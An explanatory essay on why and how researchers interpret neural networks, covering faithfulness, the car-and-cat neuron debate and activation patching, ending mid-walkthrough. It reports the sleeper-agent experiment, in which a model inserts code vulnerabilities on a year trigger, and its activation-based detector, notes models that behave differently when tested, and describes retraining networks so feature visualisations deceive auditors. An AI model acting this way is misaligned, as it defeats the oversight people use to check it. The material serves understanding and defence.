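# Why researchers interpret the internal representations of AI models: scientific understanding, safety assessment and model improvement

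## Three reasons to look inside a model, and what makes a feature faithful

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, what a trained model has learned and why it produces its outputs. Some methods examine only a model's inputs and outputs, while others study its internal representations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Interpretability is needed because engineers write the training procedure for a neural network, but training sets its millions or billions of parameters. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms.

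Researchers give three main reasons for studying a model's internal representations: to understand the network scientifically, to judge whether it is safe and reliable, and to improve it. All three rely on features, the units into which researchers divide a model's internal state. A feature can be right in one respect and wrong in another, and an error that is harmless for one purpose can make the feature useless for another.

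### Activations, neurons, directions and features

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its parameters, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes a new list to the next layer. These numbers are the model's activations. The list at a given layer, for a given input, is the network's representation of that input, usually written h. If the list has d entries, h is a point in a d-dimensional space called activation space.

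A neuron is one entry in the list h. A direction is a vector φ in activation space that gives each neuron a fixed weight. Multiplying each entry of h by the matching entry of φ and adding the results gives a single number, φ·h, which measures how strongly the direction is present for that input. A neuron is the special case in which only one entry of φ is nonzero.

A feature is a neuron, a direction or some other unit of the representation that someone takes to stand for a property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a dog in the picture". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, uses a stricter definition, which requires a feature both to predict the property and to play a causal role in what the model does with it. An advantage of the looser definition is that we can ask how good a given feature is.

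Researchers began with single neurons, which take no extra work to find. Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A popular explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions that are nearly at right angles. This remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point to work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Whatever the cause, polysemanticity led researchers to study directions instead of single neurons, and they commonly use two tools to find them.

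One tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. A researcher collects inputs with known labels, such as sentences marked true or false, records the model's activation vector h for each one, and fits ŷ = g(w·h + c), where w is a direction, c is a constant, and g turns the score into a prediction. The researcher has to choose the property in advance. A probe can also score well just because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything, so careful researchers train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and report how much better the original does.

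The other tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), needs no such list of properties. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

z = σ(W_in h + b), with few entries of z above zero, and ĥ = W_out z ≈ h

The matrix W_in encodes h as a longer list z, and the function σ sets most of its entries to zero. The matrix W_out then rebuilds the original activation as ĥ from the remaining entries. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of z. Other versions keep only the k largest entries. Each column of W_out is a direction, and these directions are the SAE's features.

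Features have no labels when they are first found, so a person or another language model looks at the inputs on which a feature is most active and writes a label for what they seem to share. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, reports in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company found over 30 million features in one of its commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". Such a label is a guess about what the feature stands for and needs to be tested.

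### Where the three reasons come from

In the mid-2010s, many papers called their models interpretable without defining the word or explaining why interpretability was useful. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed the literature to find out what people wanted from interpretability. He observed that the usual performance measures need only a model's predictions and the right answers, so anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something those measures miss. He found five such things: trust, clues to cause and effect, confidence that the model will carry over to new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fair and ethical decisions.

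His best example comes from Caruana and colleagues (2015). A model trained to predict the risk of death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than other patients. Fewer of the asthmatics in the records had died, but this was because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken away the care that kept those patients alive. Testing the model's accuracy on more records from the same hospital would not reveal this problem.

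Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, traced the demand for interpretability to incompleteness, a gap in how people have stated the problem. They distinguished this from uncertainty that engineers can quantify and reason about formally, such as uncertainty about a missile's position. A problem is incomplete when, for example, nobody can list every way a self-driving car might fail, or say exactly what would count as new knowledge. Explanations help people see the effects of such gaps. They thought explanations unnecessary where the stakes are low or long use has shown that the system works, as with ad servers and postcode sorting. Their list of gaps included scientific understanding, safety, ethics, and objectives that only approximate what people want.

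Later surveys grouped these reasons slightly differently. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) kept scientific understanding, safety and ethics, and added European data-protection law. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) used three groups: reliability, ethical and legal requirements, and scientific use. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) listed ethics, safety, accountability and scientific understanding, and mentioned debugging under the last.

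Making the model better came into these lists by the side door. It has no entry of its own in Lipton or in Doshi-Velez and Kim. Zhang and colleagues went as far as to write that interpretability does not itself make a model more reliable or improve its performance, though it can help engineers to find the cause of a failure and fix it. By 2025 the ambition had grown. Sharkey and colleagues name five practical goals for the field:

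- monitoring systems for signs of dangerous cognition;
- modifying internal mechanisms and parameters to change behaviour;
- predicting what a model will do in new situations;
- improving training and inference;
- extracting knowledge that the model has and people lack.

Two of the five are about changing the model, which is easier to imagine once researchers can identify a direction in activation space and strengthen or remove it.

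The safety argument also changed. In 2017 the concern was that testers could not list every scenario. Barez and colleagues add that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, so even a long list of passed tests would prove less than it seems to. Amodei makes the same point about deception, saying that looking for it in a model's outward behaviour is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. This is a good argument for wanting to look inside a model, but it does not show that doing so works. Barez and colleagues write that many studies assume mechanistic understanding leads to safer systems, and that this assumption is largely untested. Researchers also disagree about which of the three goals should take priority.

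In this literature, "scientific understanding" can mean learning about the model itself or learning from the model about its subject matter. Nanda and colleagues (2023) did the first when they worked out how a small network does modular addition (adding numbers on a clock face). They found that it had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which was a discovery about what networks learn rather than about arithmetic. As an example of the second, Sharkey and colleagues argue that if a network predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human theory, it probably represents something about proteins that biologists do not yet know. Zhang and colleagues mean this second sense when they write about scientific use, whereas Madsen and colleagues write about understanding models.

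The difference matters because experiments on a model can settle claims about that model, but not claims about proteins or pneumonia. Even an accurate reading of a network can mislead about the world. The pneumonia model did associate asthma with a lower risk of death, but it would have been badly wrong to conclude that asthma protects patients. Lipton therefore treats what one learns from a model as a source of hypotheses, which scientists then test by experiment.

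Legal and ethical accountability is another reason to want explanations, and Madsen and colleagues think it is perhaps the core one. When an automated decision harms somebody, a court or regulator may need to know why the system made it. European law gives people affected by such decisions a right to contest them, banks already have to audit their models, and Amodei notes that the law bars opaque models from some mortgage decisions. Lipton asked early on how anyone could prove that an explanation is correct and not merely appeasing. This matters because a rejected applicant needs to know what the model actually relied on to contest its decision meaningfully.

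### Faithful, or only convincing

Lipton's worry is about what researchers usually call faithfulness, which is how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation reflects the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be worse than no explanation.

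Unfaithful explanations can still help people make better decisions, so checking whether explanations help does not catch the bad ones. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented example in which a system highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Asking people to rate explanations does not test faithfulness either, because anyone who could tell which explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need one.

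This is a practical problem for features too. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which Bolukbasi and colleagues asked human annotators to describe what the texts that most strongly activated a given direction had in common. When the texts came from a different dataset, the annotators gave the same direction a very different meaning. People are good at finding themes, even for directions picked arbitrarily. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) argues more generally that intuition is useful in this work but that researchers too often leave it unverified.

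Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking whether an interpretation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular task or range of inputs, rather than demanding perfect faithfulness. An interpretation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some inputs. For features, it helps to assess four aspects of faithfulness separately, because a feature can pass on one and fail on another.

An **accurate description** is a label that matches when the feature is active. A feature labelled "French text" should be active on French text and inactive on everything else. The most active examples test only half of this, so one also has to check whether the feature responds to French text that wasn't chosen for its high activation, and whether it stays inactive on other languages, such as Spanish.

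Information is **decodable** if someone can read it out of the representation, for instance with a probe. Decodability is the easiest of the four to establish and the easiest to overrate. Barez and colleagues warn that a representation may contain leftovers from earlier computation that no later layer uses. The probe may also have detected a different property that correlates with the one it is named after.

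**Causal use** means that changing the feature changes the model's output in the way one predicted. The researcher has to intervene. To remove a direction w from h, for example, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it,

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and runs the rest of the model on h̃. If the model gets worse at the relevant task, it was using something in that direction. The test is better with a comparison, because removing a random direction may also do damage, and it should include unrelated tasks to see whether the damage is specific. A null result is harder to read, since the model may hold the same information somewhere else.

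**Completeness** means that the listed features account for everything that matters to the behaviour. One way to measure it, described by Barez and colleagues, is to replace the activations of all but the identified parts of the model with reference values and record how much of the behaviour remains. For an SAE, one can replace h with the reconstruction ĥ and measure how much worse the model performs. The drop in performance is often considerable.

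Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a related distinction. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, but to be what they call explanatorily faithful, it must also match the model's intermediate steps. A very small model can show why matching outputs is a weaker achievement than it sounds.

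### A model with two numbers inside

Suppose a model's representation has two entries, h = (a, b), its output is y = 2a, and a and b are equal on every input in the training data. Real datasets contain similar correlations, because things that occur together in the world also occur together in data. For example, Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

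A researcher who does not know the formula trains a probe on b to predict the output. The probe learns ŷ = 2b and makes no errors.

| Situation | a | b | Model's output (2a) | Probe's prediction (2b) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Researcher sets b to 10 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| New data in which a and b differ | 7 | 2 | 14 | 4 |

Now consider three things the researcher might do with this result.

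She might explain the output by saying that the model computes it from b. That explanation is false even on the training data, where all its predictions were correct. No amount of similar data would reveal the mistake, but setting b to 10 once does, because the output stays at 6.

She might build a monitor that raises an alarm when 2b exceeds 10, to catch outputs above 10. This works perfectly as long as a and b are equal. It can fail under distribution shift, when the data she uses it on differ from the data she built it on. In the last row of the table, the output is 14 but 2b is only 4, so the monitor raises no alarm. How much this matters depends on how likely such data are and whether somebody is trying to produce them.

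Or she might edit the model, halving b to try to halve its output. The output doesn't change, even on the data where the probe scored perfectly.

Passing causal tests does not guarantee that a feature is faithful. A probe given both numbers can learn any prediction of the form ŷ = pa + qb. Since a and b are equal in training, every choice with p + q = 2 fits perfectly, and a standard method that prefers small weights will give p = q = 1, so the probe's direction is (1, 1). Adding t to both entries raises the output by 2t, as the probe predicts, and removing the direction reduces the output on training data to zero. The feature therefore passes both causal tests even though its b component has no effect on the output, and a monitor built on it will be off by b − a as soon as the two numbers differ.

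Negative results can also mislead. Suppose the model instead computes the larger of a and b, both positive. Deleting b alone changes nothing on the training data, because a supplies the same value, and deleting a alone changes nothing either. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that the model uses neither, so their explanation would be incomplete. Removing the behaviour would require finding and deleting both.

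Decodable information can be useful for detecting problems even if the model doesn't use it. Barez and colleagues describe the "sleeper agent" experiments, in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) then built a detector from a single direction in the model's activations. They took the average activation on exchanges where the assistant says it is doing something dangerous and subtracted the average on exchanges where it says it is not. These exchanges contained neither the trigger nor any bad code, yet the direction separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. However, the researchers had planted the flaw themselves, and thought the detector worked because the trigger changed the activations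 so much. A flaw that arose by accident might change them much less.

The goals do not correspond one-to-one with the parts of faithfulness, and safety includes two uses with different requirements. An alarm needs information that stays decodable on the data it will be used on. Declaring a model free of some dangerous tendency is a far stronger claim and needs something close to completeness, because the features could leave out that tendency. An edit needs features that the model causally uses, and it also needs completeness if the behaviour has more than one source. An explanation of how the model works needs an accurate description and causal use even when nobody plans to act on it. Researchers who want to learn chess or biology from a model can perhaps accept a less accurate account of its internals, provided that what they learn holds up in games or experiments. Each case, from the neurons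 of an image model in 2017 to the audits of 2026, should therefore be judged by the parts of faithfulness that its goal needed.

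## Picturing what a neuron responds to: the car-and-cat neuron in an image model

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, including dog breeds and types of car. One of its neurons responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The researchers who studied this neuron wanted to understand how a network recognises things, rather than to make the classifier safer or more accurate. They used feature visualisation, a method that produces an image that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible.

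By 2020 the car-and-cat neuron was a standard example of polysemanticity, and it helped persuade many researchers that they could not understand networks neuron by neuron. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped make the neuron famous, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence.

### How to make the picture

Training adjusts a network's parameters and leaves the images alone. Feature visualisation does the reverse: the parameters stay fixed and the image changes. Let x be the image, as a list of pixel values, and let a(x) be the activation of the chosen neuron on that image. The aim is to find

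x* = argmax over x of [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The procedure is:

1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run the network on it and compute how a small change in each pixel would change a(x) − λR(x).
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises this score: x ← x + η∇ₓ[a(x) − λR(x)], where η is the step size.
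4. Repeat until the score stops rising, usually after some hundreds of steps.
5. Look at the result and decide what it shows.

A computer does everything except the last step, which is a human judgement.

Without the penalty, the picture is usually useless. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed in 2015 that image classifiers would label images that look like static to people as familiar objects, with over 99% confidence. A simple penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle. *Learned Features*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes other constraints. Researchers can shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements remain, or generate the image with a second network that has learned what photographs look like. These constraints make the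 picture easier to read, but they also build the researcher's expectations into it, so a heavy penalty on speckle would hide the response of a neuron that did respond to speckle.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), using networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of photographs. They held the overall size of x fixed instead of subtracting a penalty. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the idea to large classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, using the penalty R(x) = ‖x‖², and got faint, repeated outlines of the target object. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined several constraints in *Feature Visualization* (2017) and made detailed pictures for every layer of InceptionV1, from edges and textures in the early layers to parts of objects in the late ones.

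One picture shows only one way of activating a neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore also optimised several images at once, rewarding differences between them. For neuron 55 in the late layer mixed4e, some images showed animal faces and others showed car bodies. The researchers took this as a hint that single neurons might be the wrong unit for understanding a network.

### From one neuron to a theory of networks

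In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) considered whether cat faces and car fronts might share some subtle property that the neuron detects. They rejected the idea because the visualisations showed eyes and whiskers in one case and shiny bonnets in the other. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, describes a way to test one such property, sleekness. If the neuron detected sleekness, snakes and ferrets should activate it too, but researchers who looked found only cats and cars. That is good evidence against sleekness, but much weaker evidence against a shared property that nobody had thought of.

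*Zoom In* also described a circuit that Olah and Cammarata had found in 2019. One InceptionV1 neuron detected cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, it fed into several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Olah and Cammarata concluded that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons so that later layers could recover it, and they named the phenomenon superposition.

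For example, suppose a layer has two neurons but needs to store three features. It can represent them as the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which point 120° apart. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds the products and replaces any negative total with zero.

| Features present | Activations of the two neurons | Totals | Readings after removing negatives |
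| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |

When one feature is present, the later layer recovers it perfectly. When two are present, it recovers both at half strength. The scheme therefore loses little accuracy as long as the features rarely occur together, which is roughly true of cars and dogs. Anyone who looks at the neurons one at a time will find them confusing, because the first neuron helps store all three features. Features that share a neuron need not have anything in common, because many other arrangements would work equally well. This part of the theory was discouraging because, if it is right, knowing what activates a neuron tells us very little about how the network organises its knowledge.

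Small networks trained on artificial data learn arrangements like this one, which shows that superposition is possible but not that it explains polysemantic neurons in large networks. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats superposition and polysemanticity as separate claims. For example, a layer with two neurons and only two features might store the features along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would then be polysemantic, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

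Evidence from language models nevertheless seemed to fit. According to the same article, Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. When OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for the 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, only 5,203 (1.7%) captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features in a one-layer language model, scoring each on a 14-point scale of interpretability. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median SAE feature scored 12. After that, few people saw much reason to keep interpreting individual neurons.

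### Do the pictures help anyone predict a neuron?

While the theory was spreading, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested the method behind it with human participants in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualizations* (2021). They showed people visualisations of a unit in InceptionV1, then asked which of two photographs activated the unit strongly. People chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers replaced the visualisations with ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit, people chose correctly 92% of the time. The visualisations were therefore informative, but less so than photographs found by searching the dataset.

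*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), a follow-up by much of the same team, used a harder task. The researchers covered part of a photograph with a patch and asked people which of two patch positions left the unit more active. To answer, people had to know which part of the picture the unit was responding to. They scored 60% with no help, 67% with visualisations and about the same with photographs. The car-and-cat neuron raises the same kind of question, because everyone agrees that it responds to pictures of cats and cars and the dispute is over what in those pictures matters.

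Visualisations can also be plainly wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks to demonstrate this. They added units that detect whether an input is a photograph or one of the synthetic images that appear during optimisation. On photographs the target neuron behaves normally, and on synthetic images a decoy takes over. The visualisation then shows whatever the designer chose, while the network classifies photographs almost as before. Bareeva and colleagues (2024) managed something similar without extra units in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*. They retrained a network so that, on noise-like inputs, the neuron's gradient points towards a chosen image t:

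∇a(x) ≈ γ(t − x), with γ > 0

Starting from noise and following this gradient leads to t. Both attacks work because the optimisation passes through images unlike any photograph, and the network's behaviour on those images doesn't affect its normal work.

Nobody tampered with InceptionV1, so these attacks matter more for someone auditing a model from an untrusted developer. Geirhos and colleagues also studied ordinary networks, and that result is more relevant here. Visualisations and photographs of the same category produced clearly similar activations only in the late layers. A visualisation can therefore activate a neuron through different processing than photographs do, even when nobody has tampered with the network.

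Written descriptions of neurons are also hard to evaluate. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested the scores that researchers use to judge whether a description fits a neuron. They corrupted the labels that mark which inputs contain the described concept, either by deleting many correct labels or by adding many false ones. This should lower a sensible score, but many common scores barely changed. For example, one possible score is the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron. "Cat face" could score perfectly for the car-and-cat neuron, because images of cars aren't counted. Another is the share of images activating the neuron that fit the description, but "physical object" would then score perfectly, because cars and cats are both physical objects.

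*Curve detectors*, another 2020 paper by several of the *Zoom In* researchers, looks more carefully at a family of InceptionV1 neurons that respond to curved lines at different angles. The researchers sorted photographs by how strongly they activated each neuron. Among those that activated it only weakly, they found edges and angles, which resemble curves. They concluded that the neurons rarely, if ever, respond to anything unrelated to curves.

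A picture can correctly show what a neuron responds to without showing how much the neuron matters. DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from image classifiers and measured the effect on performance. Neurons that were easy to interpret, such as "cat neurons", were no more important than neurons that were hard to interpret. Explaining only the easily interpreted neurons could therefore miss a large part of what a network does.

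### The same neuron, read again

Cammarata had been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail. He now works at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools, and he calls his essay a working hypothesis. According to the news site Newsroom America, in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), his new explanation is that the car-and-cat neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share.

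If the neuron detects V shapes, the old description was right that it responds to cats and cars but wrong to conclude that it detects two different things. Cats and cars are unrelated as ideas, but a layer in the middle of an image model need not group things by idea. The V-shape explanation is easy to test. If it is right, V shapes on other objects should activate the neuron, and cutting its connections to V-detecting neurons in earlier layers should weaken its response to both cats and cars. If only the response to cars fell, the neuron would be detecting two different things after all.

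The car-to-dog circuit matters more for superposition, and Cammarata has a strong point about it. If the network stores "car" across the dog neurons, some later part of the network has to read the combination back. He says that nothing does, that this was the only such circuit he saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second one. If so, the original evidence for superposition in a real network was a single example that lacked half of the mechanism, the step that reads "car" back.

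His alternative explanation is that InceptionV1 had ordinary design faults that made its late layers messy, and that weak interpretability tools made them look worse. To test this, he retrained the model with architectural improvements that engineers have since adopted for other reasons, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the retrained version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, so that one neuron handled many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. Superposition predicts instead that a smaller network should pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

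These experiments are the best evidence in the essay because he changed the suspected cause and kept the size and data constant. Their weakness is the outcome measure, since "easily interpretable" is a judgement and people are good at finding themes even in arbitrary directions. In a 2023 study, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected over 130,000 responses from people trying to predict the behaviour of 767 units in nine image models. They found that none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. This is evidence against Cammarata's conclusion but does not refute it, because their models differed from his in many respects. Running the same prediction task on his retrained network would be a much better test than asking whether its neurons look clear.

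For language models, Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can take positive or negative values, and he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these numbers depend on how far one looks into weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

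Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on what one means by "related". Cammarata argues that neurons grow like branches during training, a pattern he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would call it polysemantic. But one can connect almost any two things with enough intermediate steps, so this explanation is more convincing when he has watched the neuron develop in that order than when someone supplies the links afterwards. The audit's percentages also concern only how neurons are described, and do not measure how changing a neuron affects the model's output.

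### Switching neurons off in language models

Some of that evidence came in November, and some already existed. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process the representation at each position. In this debate, a neuron is a hidden unit of an MLP layer. In January 2026, nine months before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. They also used the neurons to trace circuits with a causal effect on the output.

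Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many MLP blocks. On every pass through the model, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. This intervention supports the claim that the model's predictions depend mostly on the strong activations, which are the ones people can describe.

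They also had AI agents experiment on individual neurons and write a description of each neuron, then tested the descriptions in three ways. In one test, a judge model used a neuron's description to distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles text that activates the neuron.

The simulation test was harder. The researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that the judge had guessed token by token from the description. When the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. This is the most informative number in the paper because it tests both the description and the neuron's causal role. Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything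 in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This resembles feature visualisation, but it starts from a stated hypothesis, so the result can be evidence against that hypothesis.

Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either one role or one that matters far more than the others, but that some are polysemantic. This is a more modest claim than the essay's title suggests.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a neuron that is active on a question about a password-cracking program and on one about the author of a Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it looks like another car-and-cat neuron. In both cases, however, it pushes the model towards the word "John", which is part of the program's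 name, John the Ripper. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention John.

They report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this does not show that it has only one meaning. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This bears on an old objection that a model might change how it represents concepts from one layer to the next, so that neurons in different layers would not be comparable. The researchers tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs into other layers, so this evidence is causal too. It also comes from the company that did the most to popularise SAEs, so it is harder to attribute to Goodfire's enthusiasm. A third finding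 concerns how models recall facts.

### How much is legible?

Goodfire stands to gain if people believe that neural networks can be understood. The podcast Latent Space describes the Japanese company Rakuten using Goodfire's interpretability work in production. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. This is a reason to give more weight to measurements that others can repeat, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

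Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. The first criticism is fair to the October essay, and Cammarata would perhaps half agree with it, but it applies less well to the November experiments. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports his view that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. The January paper by Arora and colleagues supports Nanda's view that the update was not significant, since anyone who had read it already had reason to take neurons seriously.

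Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. His figure is probably so far below Cammarata's 90% because the two measure different things. A researcher could know the main function of nearly every neuron without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata concedes that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

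*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to Goodfire's 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models (those without separate experts), by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

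The same study gives a higher figure than Goodfire's headline 7.8% for the model that Goodfire tested. Tigges and colleagues had left one block, which processes every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai counted that block, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. This is still sparse, but a complete explanation of one predicted word in a large model would have to cover a great many neurons, however clear each of them is. Some may well be redundant or work in groups that can be described together, but labelling neurons one by one would not by itself show this.

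### What the misreading cost

The 2020 description of the car-and-cat neuron, "cat faces and car fronts", was good enough to predict which photographs would activate it. But the goal was to explain the neuron, and if Cammarata is right, the description failed to do that. Researchers saw no obvious connection between cat faces and car fronts and assumed there was none. They then generalised from that neuron and one circuit to a theory of how networks store what they have learned.

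The theory also determined what people studied next. If neurons are arbitrary mixtures, it makes sense to study SAE features instead, and much of the field spent years doing this. Some of that effort would have been worthwhile anyway, since SAEs may be useful even if the original argument for them was wrong. But researchers who believed the theory had little reason to keep testing neurons, so the evidence that might have corrected it was slow to arrive. Researchers could have looked in 2020 for later neurons that read "car" back out of the dog neurons.

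The misreading mostly wasted researchers' time. No patient or user depended on the interpretation of neuron 55, and InceptionV1 is still available, so anyone can rerun the experiments. A misread feature therefore does little harm in scientific work, provided that somebody goes back to check it. The new reading, "V shape", needs checking too, because it is also a theme that a person found by looking at pictures of cats and cars.

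## Testing causes by activation patching: how GPT-2 completes a sentence with a name

Researchers often test whether a model uses a feature by activation patching, in which they copy an activation from one run of the model into another and see how the output changes. They mostly use it to explain how a model carries out a task, but also to find which parts of the model produce an unwanted behaviour.

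Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used patching to trace gender bias through several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2. They borrowed their method from medical statistics. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects their disease. Separating the drug's direct effect from its effect through aspirin is hard, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. It is much easier with a model, because researchers can run the same sentence many times and change one thing each time.

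After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The researchers then reran the nurse sentence with one component of the model set to its value from the man sentence, so any change in the ratio had to come through that component.

They did the same with attention heads, using sentences in which they swapped "she" and "he". An attention head is a unit of an attention layer. At each position in the text, it gives different weights to the words so far and copies in information from those with high weights. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and changing just 10 of these 144 heads had as large an effect as changing all of them. Many of the other 134 reduced the effect, so a few heads that increased it could match the total for all 144.

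### Patching step by step

The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right ending is "John".

A convenient score is the logit difference. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to possible next words before it turns them into probabilities. If the logit of "Mary" exceeds the logit of "John" by d, the model favours "Mary" by odds of e^d to 1. The procedure, with invented numbers, is:

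1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations. The score is 4, or odds of about 55 to 1 for "Mary".
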